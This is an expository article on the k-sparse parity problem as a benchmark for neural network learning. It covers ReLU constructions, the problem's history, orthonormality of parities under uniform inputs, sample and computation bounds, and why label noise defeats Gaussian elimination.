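# The k-sparse parity problem as a test of how gradient-trained neural networks learn Boolean functions

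## What is the k-sparse parity problem, and why is it used to test neural networks?

The k-sparse parity problem is a learning task from theoretical computer science. Each input is a string of n signs, each +1 or −1, and its label is the product of the signs at k fixed positions. The learner isn't told which positions these are and must learn from labeled examples to predict the labels of new strings. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023) describes the task as a light bulb and n switches, of which only k affect the bulb. Flipping any of those k toggles the bulb, flipping any other does nothing, and the learner has to identify the k switches from a log of random settings.

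Neural networks can learn small instances of this task by gradient descent, the standard way of training them. But the amount of training needed rises steeply with k, and theorists can prove a good deal about why. Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning High-Degree Parities*, call parities a standard benchmark for learning algorithms.

### The task in signs and in bits

Write S for the hidden set of k positions. The parity function on S is

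χ_S(x) = the product of x_i over all i in S.

The inputs come from the Boolean hypercube, the set of all 2^n strings of n signs. Under the uniform measure every string is equally likely, so the signs behave like n independent fair coin flips. The experimenter draws S at random once and keeps it fixed. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) defines solving the task with error ε as matching χ_S on at least a fraction 1 − ε of strings from the same distribution. Hiding S matters because, as Shoshani and Shamir (2025) point out in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, a trivial "algorithm" for any set known in advance can ignore the data and return χ_S.

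Parity is the XOR function in different notation. XOR returns 1 when an odd number of its input bits are 1. Replacing each bit b with the sign (−1)^b turns 0 into +1 and 1 into −1. Multiplying the signs adds the bits in the exponent, so the product is −1 exactly when an odd number of the relevant bits are 1. Some papers use bits and others use signs, which are more convenient for proofs because parity becomes a product whose average is easy to compute.

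Here is the whole function for n = 3 and S = {1, 2}. The last column shows a wrong guess at the rule, which uses position 3 instead of position 2.

| x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | XOR of bits 1 and 2 | label χ_S = x₁x₂ | wrong guess x₁x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| +1 | −1 | +1 | 1 | −1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | +1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
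| −1 | +1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +1 |

The irrelevant sign x₃ agrees with the label in four of the eight rows, but so do x₁ and x₂, which determine the label. The wrong guess x₁x₃, which has one of the two positions right, also agrees in four rows. Only the full product x₁x₂ does better than chance, and it agrees in all eight rows.

### The student network and its training

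Work on this problem borrows two words from the statistical physics of learning. The teacher is the fixed function that produces the labels, here χ_S, and the student is the network that learns from them. The usual student is a two-layer network with r hidden units:

f(x) = u₁[w₁·x + b₁]₊ + … + u_r[w_r·x + b_r]₊ + β

Each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of the n inputs, adds a constant b_j (its bias), and applies the rectifier [z]₊ = max(z, 0), also called a ReLU. The output f(x) is the sum of the hidden units' values weighted by u_j, plus a constant β in some versions. The network predicts the sign of f(x). Its width, r, is the number of hidden units. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) uses a typical recent set-up, with n = 40, k = 3 and r = 1,000. It also trains a small transformer, the architecture behind language models, which takes in the 40 signs as a sequence of tokens.

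Training starts from random weights and lowers a loss, a number that measures how badly f(x) fits the label y. Common choices are the square loss (y − f(x))² and the hinge loss max(0, 1 − y·f(x)), which drops to zero once the output has the right sign with some room to spare. Proofs often use the correlation loss −y·f(x) because its derivative is so simple. The gradient of the loss lists how fast the loss changes with each parameter, and stochastic gradient descent (SGD) repeatedly steps against it:

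θ ← (1 − λ)θ − η · (average gradient over a batch of B examples)

θ stands for all the parameters, η is the learning rate, and λ is the weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero.

The batch average, which is all an experimenter has, estimates the population gradient, the average over the entire input distribution. For this task, that means all 2^n strings. The estimate's typical error shrinks like 1/√B, so halving it takes four times as many examples. Theorists mostly reason about the population gradient because it depends only on the teacher and the current weights, not on which examples were sampled.

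Training can be online or offline. In online training, every step uses fresh examples, so T steps use TB examples. Barak and colleagues work mainly in this setting. In offline training, the experimenter fixes one set of examples and reuses it throughout. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), for instance, uses n = 20 and k = 3, and in its smaller version draws 600 strings out of about a million and puts roughly half of them in the training set. A network trained offline can fit the labels of its training strings without finding the rule, which online training mostly rules out. Its accuracy on new strings may then stay at the level of guessing for a long time, or permanently. If that accuracy rises long after the network has fitted the training examples, researchers call this grokking.

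### A few hidden units are enough

One might suspect that networks struggle with parity because parity is an awkward shape for them to represent. It isn't. For k = 2 there is an identity that one can check by hand:

x₁x₂ = |x₁ + x₂| − 1

When k = 2 and the inputs are ±1, the label x₁x₂ equals |x₁ + x₂| − 1. If the two signs agree, their sum is +2 or −2 and the expression equals 1. If they differ, the sum is 0 and the expression equals −1. An absolute value is the sum of two rectifiers, |z| = [z]₊ + [−z]₊. So a network computes the label exactly if it has the hidden units [x₁ + x₂]₊ and [−x₁ − x₂]₊, output weights of 1, an output constant of −1, and zero weight on the other n − 2 inputs.

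The trick generalizes because the label depends on the relevant signs only through their sum. Call the sum s. If m of the k relevant signs are −1, then s = k − 2m and the label is (−1)^m. The sum therefore takes only k + 1 values, from −k to k in steps of 2, and the label flips from each value to the next. Plotted against s it is a zigzag. Rectifiers draw zigzags easily, since each unit can add one bend to the line. For k = 3, four units do it:

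χ_S(x) = [4 − s]₊ − 4[2 − s]₊ + 8[−s]₊ − 12[−2 − s]₊

At s = 3 only the first unit is active and the output is 1. At s = 1 the output is 3 − 4 = −1, at s = −1 it is 5 − 12 + 8 = 1, and at s = −3 it is 7 − 20 + 24 − 12 = −1.

Shoshani and Shamir give the construction for every k. A width of k + 1 suffices, and the norm of the whole parameter vector is at most 6k^(3/2), so the weights need not be enormous. Adding a constant at the output saves one unit, which is why the network for k = 2 needed only two, and Barak and colleagues treat k as the minimum width for ReLU units. These widths don't depend on the input length n, so a network that reads a thousand signs needs no more hidden units for a 3-sparse parity than one that reads ten. When a student with 1,000 units fails to learn such a teacher, it has enough units to represent the parity, but training has failed to find the right weights.

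### Why researchers use this teacher

The most practical advantage of the task is that the experimenter knows which features the network should learn. Nobody can list those features for photographs, but for a parity they are the k positions in S, so one can check whether the trained network's first-layer weights are large on those positions and small elsewhere. Accuracy is also easy to interpret, since a value near 50% means the network has learned nothing that carries over to new strings. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) gives a related reason for using the task: the rule is compact and the space of irrelevant variation is much larger, so a network can fit the training labels using accidental patterns in the sample but needs the rule itself to reach high test accuracy.

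Experimenters can also adjust the difficulty by changing n and k. There are "n choose k" possible sets S, and this count grows roughly like n^k for small k. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025), which compares optimizers, uses the pairs (n, k) = (400, 2), (100, 3) and (50, 4). These give 79,800, 161,700 and 230,300 candidate sets, so three tasks that look quite different have search spaces of similar size. The choice of S makes no difference on average, because the usual networks and random starting weights treat all input positions alike. Many papers therefore put the relevant bits first. Some experiments also flip some of the labels at random. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, does this to control how reliable a feature is separately from how hard it is to extract, and chooses parity because it is simple, well studied, provably hard and easy to control.

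Parity differs from other adjustable toy tasks because it gives no partial credit, as the table above showed for n = 3. In most learning problems, a network that has found some of the relevant inputs predicts a little better than chance, and training can build on that. In parity, finding only some of them gives no improvement over chance. *Learning with Shallow Neural Networks on Cluster-Structured Features* (2026) explains that the label is uncorrelated with every strict subset of the relevant coordinates, so a learner has to identify all of them. More generally, different parities are orthonormal under the uniform measure, which has a short proof. For a learner whose only feedback is the accuracy of its guess, every wrong set therefore gives the same accuracy, even one with k − 1 correct positions. Barak and colleagues chose uniform inputs to get this hard version of the problem, since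 earlier work had shown that networks learn parities efficiently when the input distribution itself contains information about S.

The k-sparse parity problem is interesting because its solution is tiny, as the four-unit network in the last section shows, but a network has to search for it without partial credit. Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026) quantify this contrast in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*. Once S is known, a network whose width is proportional to k can represent the teacher, whatever n is. When S is unknown, the hidden layer must start out far more varied for gradients of limited precision to detect S, by a factor that grows as a power of n when k is above 2. Many explanations of why large networks help concern what they can express. Since a small network can already express a sparse parity, the problem instead tests whether training can find the solution.

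Finally, experiments on sparse parity can be compared with theory. Simple counting shows how few examples would identify S in principle, and known lower bounds show how much work a broad class of algorithms, including noisy gradient descent, must do to find it. Researchers can therefore compare a measured training time with the best possible time, or with the time needed to try all the candidate sets, whereas training times on photographs have no such benchmarks. Researchers have used parities in this way to distinguish between methods. Abbe and colleagues list results that favour convolutional networks over fully connected ones, trained networks over kernel methods (which learn with fixed features), and a curriculum of easier examples over standard training.

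### From XOR to sparse parity

In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of networks without trainable hidden units. XOR, the parity of two bits, became the best-known example of a function that the simplest of these networks cannot compute. Suppose a single unit outputs 1 when w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ exceeds a threshold t. XOR requires w₁ > t for the input 10, w₂ > t for 01, and 0 ≤ t for 00. Adding the first two inequalities gives w₁ + w₂ > 2t ≥ t, so the unit also outputs 1 on the input 11, where XOR is 0.

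Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985), in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, explained why networks without hidden units fail on XOR. These networks give similar outputs to similar inputs, but XOR requires the same output for 00 and 11, which differ in every bit. Adding a hidden unit that switches on only for 11 solves the problem by cancelling the output for that input. Minsky and Papert had noted that hidden units would help, but there was no good rule for training them. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams proposed back-propagation, which computes gradients layer by layer and is still in use, and trained networks with it on XOR and larger parities.

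Researchers then used parity to measure how training time scales with the number of inputs. In *Scaling Relationships in Back-propagation Learning*, Tesauro and Janssens (1988) trained networks to compute the parity of all n inputs, for n from 2 to 8, and found that training time grew roughly as 4^n. Around the same time, physicists began to study "parity machines", networks whose output is the sign of a product of k weighted sums, in the limit of very long inputs. Much of the later work in learning theory cited parity as a case where gradient methods provably fail.

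Sparse parity took on its present role in 2022, when Barak and colleagues instead studied how ordinary networks behave on small instances, with k of 2, 3 or 4. The networks learned them after long stretches without visible progress, and the researchers proposed sparse parity as an elementary test case for the role of computation in deep learning. The studies of grokking, optimizers and width mentioned above all use this form of the task.

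### Sparse and dense parity

The parity problem studied in 1988 differs from the one studied in 2022, and results about one are easy to misread as results about the other. A parity is sparse if k stays fixed as the input length n grows, and dense if k grows with n, as when the label is the product of half or all of the input signs. The name doesn't always show which kind a problem is. For example, Paren's "k-parity" is dense, because k is half the input length, rounded up.

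With k fixed at 3, doubling n from 20 to 40 raises the number of candidate sets from 1,140 to 9,880, a factor of about 9. With k = n/2, the same doubling raises it from 184,756 to about 138 billion, a factor of roughly 750,000.

Sparse and dense parities are hard in different senses. For a sparse parity, the training needed grows as a power of n, and that power rises with k. Abbe and colleagues cite a proof that gradient training on a two-layer network succeeds with about n^(k−1) examples, up to logarithmic factors. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) reports a matching conjecture that, for k of at least 2, ordinary fully connected networks of bounded size need at least on the order of n^(k−1) online steps. For k = 3 that is n², which is a lot of computation for large n but still feasible. A dense parity is harder because no fixed power of n is enough. When both k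 and n − k grow, gradient descent with large batches and limited precision cannot learn the parity in polynomial time from any starting weights that treat the input positions alike.

Shoshani and Shamir's theorem concerns the dense case. For two-layer ReLU networks with Gaussian starting weights, the correlation loss and a little Gaussian noise added to each step, they prove that training needs a number of steps exponential in k to make meaningful progress. Their guarantee involves the factor exp(−k/18), which is about 0.85 at k = 3, too large to rule anything out. With ordinary settings, the guarantee starts to rule out fast learning only when k is in the hundreds. The theorem is therefore consistent with networks learning 3-sparse parities and other small instances.

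In the densest case, k = n, there is only one candidate set, yet whether a network learns the parity depends on its starting weights. Abbe and colleagues prove that a two-layer ReLU network learns the full parity in polynomially many steps if its first-layer weights start as random signs. With Gaussian starting weights and slightly noisy gradients, they prove that it does no better than guessing in any polynomial number of steps. The difficulty in this case can't come from the number of possible answers, whereas in the sparse problem it largely does.

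## Why are parity functions orthonormal under uniform inputs?

In the three-bit table above, the wrong guess x₁x₃ agreed with the label x₁x₂ in four of the eight rows. For every n, any two different parities agree on exactly half of the 2^n strings, however much their sets overlap. This fact takes two short steps to prove, and the known limits on learning parities by gradient descent build on it.

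### An inner product for functions

Take two functions f and g that assign a real number to every string in the Boolean hypercube. Their inner product is the average of f·g over uniform inputs:

⟨f, g⟩ = E[f(x)g(x)] = 2^(−n) · (the sum of f(x)g(x) over all 2^n strings)

E stands for the average under the uniform measure. If we write each function as a list of its 2^n values, the inner product is the dot product of the two lists, divided by 2^n. In the textbook *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, O'Donnell (2014) scales the dot product this way so that every function with values ±1 satisfies ⟨f, f⟩ = 1 and therefore has length 1.

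When both functions take only the values ±1, the product f(x)g(x) is +1 where they agree and −1 where they disagree. So ⟨f, g⟩ is the fraction of strings on which they agree minus the fraction on which they disagree. If f is the label and g a prediction, the accuracy of the prediction is (1 + ⟨f, g⟩)/2. An inner product of 1 means perfect accuracy, and 0 means 50%. An inner product of −1 means the prediction is always wrong, which is as useful as perfect accuracy because flipping the prediction makes it always right. Papers on learning usually call this inner product the correlation between f and g.

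Two functions are orthogonal if their inner product is 0. A collection of functions is orthonormal if every two of them are orthogonal and each has length 1. The claim is that the parities are orthonormal:

⟨χ_S, χ_T⟩ = 1 if S = T, and 0 otherwise.

S and T can be any subsets of the n positions, including the empty set, whose parity is the constant function 1.

### The proof

Start by multiplying the two parities. A position that lies in both S and T contributes x_i twice, and x_i² = 1 because x_i is a sign. A position that lies in only one of the sets contributes x_i once. The product is therefore another parity:

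χ_S(x) · χ_T(x) = χ_{SΔT}(x)

The symmetric difference SΔT is the set of positions in exactly one of S and T. For example, if S = {1, 2, 5} and T = {2, 5, 7}, positions 2 and 5 cancel and the product is x₁x₇.

It remains to find the average of a single parity χ_U. Under the uniform measure the signs are independent, and the average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages:

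E[χ_U] = the product of E[x_i] over all i in U

Each sign is +1 half the time and −1 half the time, so E[x_i] = 0. The product of these averages over i in U is therefore 0 unless U is empty, in which case it is 1. Setting U = SΔT, which is empty exactly when S = T, gives an average of 1 when S = T and 0 otherwise, so the parity functions are orthonormal. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) uses the same product of averages to set up its analysis of transformers.

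The second step can also be proved without probability, by fixing a position i in U and pairing each string with the one that differs from it only at i. Flipping x_i flips the sign of χ_U, so the two values in each pair cancel and the sum over all 2^n strings is 0.

For example, if n = 3, S = {1, 2, 3} and T = {2}, then SΔT = {1, 3}, so the product of their parity functions should equal x₁x₃.

| x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | χ_S = x₁x₂x₃ | χ_T = x₂ | χ_S · χ_T |
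|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

The last column equals x₁x₃ in every row. It has four entries of +1 and four of −1, so the inner product is 0.

### Every function is a weighted sum of parities

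A real-valued function on the hypercube is a list of 2^n numbers, so the space of all such functions has 2^n dimensions. There are also 2^n subsets of n positions, and hence 2^n parities. Orthonormal functions are linearly independent: if a weighted sum of parities is zero everywhere, taking its inner product with χ_T leaves only the weight on χ_T, which must then be zero. And 2^n linearly independent functions in a space of 2^n dimensions form a basis. So every function f has exactly one expansion of the form

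f(x) = the sum of f̂(S) · χ_S(x) over all subsets S

This is the Walsh expansion, and the numbers f̂(S) are the Walsh coefficients. To find one of them, take the inner product of both sides with χ_S. Every other term vanishes, which leaves

f̂(S) = ⟨f, χ_S⟩ = E[f(x)χ_S(x)]

So the coefficient on S is also the correlation between f and the parity on S. The same space has many other bases, but *A Brief Introduction to Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Cube* (2008) explains that this one is particularly useful in computer science because each basis function computes something simple, namely whether the number of 1s in some set of bits is odd.

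O'Donnell instead constructs the expansion directly. For any string a, the product of the factors (1 + a_i·x_i)/2 for i from 1 to n is 1 when x = a and 0 for every other string, since a single mismatched sign makes its factor 0. The sum of these products over all strings a, each weighted by f(a), therefore equals f. Multiplying out the brackets leaves only constants and products of distinct signs, which are the parities.

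The sizes of the coefficients obey a strict budget. Insert the Walsh expansion of f into ⟨f, f⟩ and multiply out. Orthonormality removes every term that mixes two different sets, and what is left is Parseval's identity:

E[f(x)²] = the sum of f̂(S)² over all subsets S

If f takes only the values ±1, then f² is always 1 and the squared coefficients add up to exactly 1. Dropping some of the squares can only make the sum smaller, so for any collection of sets,

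the sum of f̂(S)² over the collection ≤ E[f(x)²]

By Bessel's inequality, the squared correlations between a function f and the parities sum to at most E[f²]. If E[f²] is at most 1, then at most 1/τ² parities can have a correlation of size τ or more with f. For n = 100 and k = 3, this means that at most 100 of the 161,700 candidate parities can have a correlation of size 0.1 or more with f. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) uses the orthogonality of parities to bound how much a gradient can depend on the hidden set.

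A predictor with values ±1 can have at most one coefficient larger than 1/2 in absolute value, a sharper limit that O'Donnell sets as an exercise. A coefficient above 1/2 means that the predictor matches that parity on more than 75% of the strings. If it matched two different parities this well, it would match both at once on more than half of the strings. The two parities would then agree on more than half of the strings, but different parities agree on exactly half. The same argument works if one or both parities have their signs flipped. So once a predictor of a hidden parity passes 75% accuracy, no other parity fits it equally well.

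### A majority vote compared with a parity

The majority of three bits shows what an easier teacher looks like. This function returns whichever sign occurs more often among x₁, x₂ and x₃, and its Walsh expansion is

Maj(x) = (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃)/2

One can find the coefficients by counting. The majority agrees with x₁ on six of the eight strings, all but the two where x₂ and x₃ both differ from x₁. That gives 6/8 − 2/8 = 1/2, and x₂ and x₃ get the same value by symmetry. The majority agrees with x₁x₂x₃ only on the two strings where all three signs are equal, which gives 2/8 − 6/8 = −1/2. The pairwise products and the constant get 0, because flipping all three signs flips the majority but leaves them unchanged. The squares add up to 4 × 1/4 = 1, as Parseval's identity requires. The majority is also the borderline case of the 75% rule above, with four coefficients of size exactly 1/2.

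The 3-sparse parity x₁x₂x₃ has a single non-zero coefficient, which equals 1. The next table compares how well different guesses predict these two teachers.

| Guess | Correlation with the majority | Accuracy | Correlation with x₁x₂x₃ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the constant 1 | 0 | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| one relevant bit, such as x₁ | 1/2 | 75% | 0 | 50% |
| two relevant bits, such as x₁x₂ | 0 | 50% | 0 | 50% |
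| all three, x₁x₂x₃ | −1/2 | 25% | 1 | 100% |

If the label is the majority of three relevant bits among n = 100, a learner can find those bits by measuring the label's correlation with each input sign separately. The correlation is 1/2 for the three relevant bits and 0 for the other 97. With 400 random examples, each estimate is typically off by about 0.05 or less, so the relevant bits are easy to identify. If the label is instead the parity of the three bits, its correlations with all 100 signs and all 4,950 products of two signs are 0. Exactly one of the 161,700 products of three signs has a non-zero correlation with the label.

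Parities are the extreme case, with only one non-zero Fourier coefficient. Conversely, if a function with values ±1 has only one non-zero coefficient, that coefficient must be +1 or −1 by Parseval's identity, so the function is a parity or its negation.

### No credit for a partly correct guess

Suppose the label is χ_S and a learner tests the guess χ_T. Because parity functions are orthonormal, the correlation is 0 unless T = S, so, as Barak and colleagues note, the learner cannot tell from the scores of wrong guesses which positions are correct. A learner that has already found k − 1 of the positions would need to try only n − k + 1 candidates for the last one, but it cannot tell from the scores that it is so close.

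Predictors more complex than a parity, such as a large network that reads most of the input, also do no better than chance if they leave out a single relevant position. Let J be any set of positions that does not contain all of S, and fix the signs in J to any values. Some position i in S lies outside J, and its sign x_i is still +1 or −1 with equal probability. Flipping x_i flips the label, so the label is also +1 or −1 with equal probability, whatever the signs in J are. The label is therefore independent of those signs. For a 3-sparse parity on 100 bits, J can contain 99 positions, including two of the three relevant ones, and those 99 signs together still carry no information about the label.

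In O'Donnell's terminology, a k-sparse parity is (k − 1)-resilient, meaning that it is balanced and stays balanced when any k − 1 input bits are fixed. For k = 1, this only requires balance, and the single relevant bit is easy to find. As k increases, more tests become useless. For example, when k = 3, no function of one or two input bits correlates with the label.

The Walsh expansion also shows what this does to a loss. Let f be the output of a student network and χ_S the label. Expanding the square loss gives

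E[(f(x) − χ_S(x))²] = (f̂(S) − 1)² + the sum of f̂(T)² over all T ≠ S

A network that outputs 0 everywhere has a square loss of 1. Only the coefficient f̂(S) can bring the loss below 1, and every other nonzero coefficient increases it. So a network that outputs the exact product of the bits at k − 1 of the relevant positions has a loss of 2, which is higher than that of the network that outputs 0.

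All of this concerns averages over the whole input distribution. Individual examples are much more informative, because a wrong set predicts the wrong label on half of all strings, so each example rules out about half of the wrong sets that remain. A learner that can track all the candidates benefits from this. The number of candidates matters for a learner that sees only average scores, and Shoshani and Shamir attribute the classical hardness result for parities, roughly speaking, to the existence of 2^n mutually orthogonal parities.

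### Where the proof uses uniform inputs

The first step of the proof, χ_S·χ_T = χ_{SΔT}, is an algebraic identity, so it holds for every input distribution. The second step requires the signs to be independent and each to have mean 0, as they are under the uniform distribution. Without independence, this step can fail. If x₁ and x₂ are each uniform on ±1 but always equal, the parities on {1} and {2} agree on every input that occurs, so their correlation is 1 rather than 0.

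Now keep the signs independent but bias them, so that each has mean μ. For μ = 0.5, each sign is +1 with probability 3/4. The product of averages is then μ multiplied by itself once for each position in U, so E[χ_U] = μ^|U|, where |U| is the number of positions in U. It follows that

⟨χ_S, χ_T⟩ = μ^|SΔT|

This is not 0 unless μ is, and for μ strictly between −1 and 1 it shrinks as the two sets move apart. Suppose that S has three positions and the learner guesses a set T of three. The correlation now depends on how many positions are right:

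| Correct positions | Size of SΔT | μ = 0 | μ = 0.1 | μ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0625 |
| 0 | 6 | 0 | 0.000001 | 0.0156 |

Part of each value arises only because both parities now have a non-zero mean, μ³. Subtracting the product of the two means leaves covariances of 0.234, 0.047 and 0 in the last three rows for μ = 0.5. A guess that shares no positions with the true parity still has zero covariance with it, but a partly correct guess has positive covariance, so a learner could improve its guess one position at a time.

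Under biased inputs, single bits also become informative about the label. When each sign has mean μ = 0.5 and k = 3, a relevant sign has inner product μ² = 0.25 with the label and an irrelevant one has μ⁴ = 0.0625. More generally, *Multiple Random Oracles Are Better Than One* (2008) cites the result that, for almost every choice of biases, any k-junta correlates with each of its relevant bits. These correlations give learners a shortcut, which a later section discusses.

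Biased inputs also have an orthonormal basis, made of products of the rescaled signs φ_i = (x_i − μ)/σ instead of products of the x_i, where σ = √(1 − μ²) is the standard deviation of a sign. *Harmonic Analysis of Boolean Networks* (2011) credits this basis to Bahadur. The parity x₁x₂x₃ is no longer a member of the basis. Substituting x_i = μ + σφ_i into it gives eight terms, one for each subset of {1, 2, 3}, and for μ = 0.5 the coefficient on each single relevant bit is μ²σ, or about 0.22. In this basis the parity looks more like the majority vote did under uniform inputs. The difficulty of detecting a parity piece by piece therefore depends on both the label and the uniform measure.

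A finite training set also breaks exact orthogonality, even when it is drawn uniformly. On B random examples, the measured correlation between two different parities is the average of B fair ±1 coin flips, so its magnitude is typically about 1/√B, or roughly 0.06 for 300 examples. Some parities on the wrong sets of bits will therefore fit the training labels slightly better than chance, but they will do no better than chance on new strings.

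### Walsh functions, characters and monomials

Papers on sparse parity use several names for the functions χ_S, depending on which branch of mathematics they borrow from. According to O'Donnell's historical notes, Joseph Walsh introduced the basis in 1923 as functions on the interval from 0 to 1 that take only the values ±1. If the binary digits of a number in that interval are the input bits, each Walsh function is the parity of some of those bits. The terms "Walsh coefficient" and "Walsh expansion" come from his work.

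In 1947 and 1949 Vilenkin and Fine independently recognized the Walsh functions as characters. A character of a group is a function that turns the group's operation into multiplication of numbers. Here the operation multiplies two strings sign by sign, and a parity satisfies

χ_S(x∘y) = χ_S(x) · χ_S(y)

where x∘y is the string with entries x_i·y_i. Sines and cosines, combined into complex exponentials, are the characters of the circle in the same sense. That is why many papers call f̂(S) a Fourier coefficient. The two names refer to the same number.

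χ_S is called a monomial, as in algebra, because it is a product of distinct variables. The Walsh expansion of f is a polynomial in which no variable appears squared, since x_i² = 1. The degree of a coefficient is the degree of its monomial, which is the size of S. A k-sparse parity is a single monomial of degree k.

Coding theorists and cryptographers call parity a linear function because, in bits, it is the sum of the relevant bits modulo 2. O'Donnell points out that the parity of all n inputs has degree n as a polynomial in real-valued signs but degree 1 in arithmetic modulo 2. Units in a neural network add real numbers, and for k ≥ 2 parity is not linear over the real numbers. But an algorithm that can do arithmetic modulo 2 can treat every labeled example as a linear equation.

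## How many examples and how much computation does the problem need when any algorithm is allowed?

Each example rules out about half of the remaining wrong sets, so a learner that keeps track of all the candidates needs very few examples. The problem can take little computation or, as far as anyone knows, a great deal, depending mainly on whether some of the labels are wrong.

### The number of examples

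The inputs carry no information about S, because the experimenter draws them without regard to it. Everything the learner finds out comes from the labels, and each label has only two possible values. For given inputs, m labels form at most 2^m patterns, so the learner can give at most 2^m different answers. Write C(n,k) for the number of sets of k positions ("n choose k"). To be able to name every one of them, the learner needs 2^m ≥ C(n,k), or

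m ≥ log₂ C(n,k)

For n = 50 and k = 3, there are 50 × 49 × 48 / 6 = 19,600 possible sets S. Fourteen labels can form only 16,384 patterns, so no learner can identify a randomly chosen S more than 84% of the time. Always identifying S takes at least 15 labels, which can form 32,768 patterns.

Slightly more than the minimum number of examples is enough to identify the true set with high probability. A wrong set matches m independent examples with probability 2^(−m). By the union bound, the chance that at least one of the 19,599 wrong sets matches them all is at most the sum of the individual chances, 19,599 × 2^(−m). This sum is 0.0093 at m = 21, so 21 examples give a better than 99% chance that only the true set fits.

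For a failure probability of δ, log₂ C(n,k) + log₂(1/δ) examples suffice. A 99% guarantee requires about seven more examples than the minimum of log₂ C(n,k), whatever n and k are. Doubling the length of a long input adds about k examples, because it multiplies the number of candidate sets by roughly 2^k.

### Searching through the sets

Exhaustive search tests the candidate sets one at a time and rejects a wrong one at its first mismatch, which comes after two examples on average. This is quick for small instances: with n = 50 and k = 3, it takes at most about 40,000 comparisons.

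The time needed to test every possible set of k inputs grows roughly as n^k. With n = 1,000 and k = 10, there are about 2.6 × 10^23 sets, and a computer that tested a billion per second would need over eight million years. Yet 85 examples are enough to identify the correct set S with 99% probability.

A faster method searches for two halves of S. Suppose k is even and S consists of two sets A and B of k/2 positions each. Then y = χ_A(x)·χ_B(x), and multiplying both sides by χ_A(x) gives y·χ_A(x) = χ_B(x) on every example. The learner computes the pattern of signs that each half-sized set produces on the examples and stores the patterns in a table. Then, for each candidate A, it looks up the pattern of y·χ_A(x) in the table. This takes about n^(k/2) time and memory. For n = 1,000 and k = 10, there are about 8 trillion half-sized sets, so the computation is large but feasible.

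### Solving linear equations instead

Without wrong labels there is a much faster method that doesn't search at all. Write the examples in bits and let s_i be 1 if position i is in S and 0 otherwise. The label is then the sum of b_i·s_i modulo 2, a linear equation in the unknowns s_i. Here are four examples for n = 4:

| Input bits | Label | Equation modulo 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 1 | s₁ + s₂ = 1 |
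| 0110 | 1 | s₂ + s₃ = 1 |
| 0111 | 1 | s₂ + s₃ + s₄ = 1 |
| 1110 | 0 | s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0 |

Adding two equations cancels every unknown that occurs in both, because 1 + 1 = 0 modulo 2. Adding the equations for 1100 and 1110 gives s₃ = 1. The equation for 0110 then gives s₂ = 0, and the one for 1100 gives s₁ = 1. Adding the equations for 0110 and 0111 gives s₄ = 0. So S = {1, 3}.

Gaussian elimination is the standard method for solving linear systems. *Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications* (2026) gives its running time as on the order of mn² steps for m equations in n unknowns, or about n³ when m is close to n. The exponent doesn't depend on k, and the method works equally well for dense parities.

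Gaussian elimination needs more examples than the statistical minimum because it doesn't use the size of S, so it must single out S from all 2^n subsets. By the union bound, n + 7 examples are enough for a 99% chance of a unique solution.

| n | k | Minimum examples | Examples for 99% | Candidate sets | Examples for elimination | Steps for elimination, about n³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 | 15 | 21 | 19,600 | 57 | 125,000 |
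| 1,000 | 3 | 28 | 34 | 166 million | 1,007 | 1 billion |
| 1,000 | 10 | 78 | 85 | 2.6 × 10^23 | 1,007 | 1 billion |

Even with perfect labels, the known methods trade data against computation. With only 21 examples for n = 50 and k = 3, the learner has 21 equations, which leave at least 2^29 (about 537 million) solutions. Very probably only one of them has exactly three positions, but Gaussian elimination gives no quick way to find it. Avrim Blum asked in 1996 whether some algorithm can learn noiseless parities efficiently from so few examples. *On learning k-parities with and without noise* (2015) still treats the question as open, and suggests that progress on it should come before any attempt to beat n^(k/2) at constant noise rates.

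### Why a few wrong labels ruin elimination

If one label in the small system is flipped, so that the string 1100 has label 0, adding its equation to the one for 1110 gives s₃ = 0 instead of 1. The remaining steps give s₂ = 1, s₁ = 1 and s₄ = 0, so elimination returns {1, 2}. This set has the right size and fits all four labels, including the false one, but it predicts the labels of new strings no better than guessing.

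Label noise does much more damage in larger systems, because elimination adds up many equations to isolate each unknown. Suppose that each label is wrong independently with probability η, the noise rate. A single label has correlation 1 − 2η with the correct one. A sum of t such equations has a correlation of only (1 − 2η)^t with the correct value (*Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time*, 2026). With n = 50, elimination typically adds about 25 equations per unknown. At η = 0.1, the correlation falls to 0.8^25, or about 0.004, so each recovered bit is correct only slightly more than half the time.

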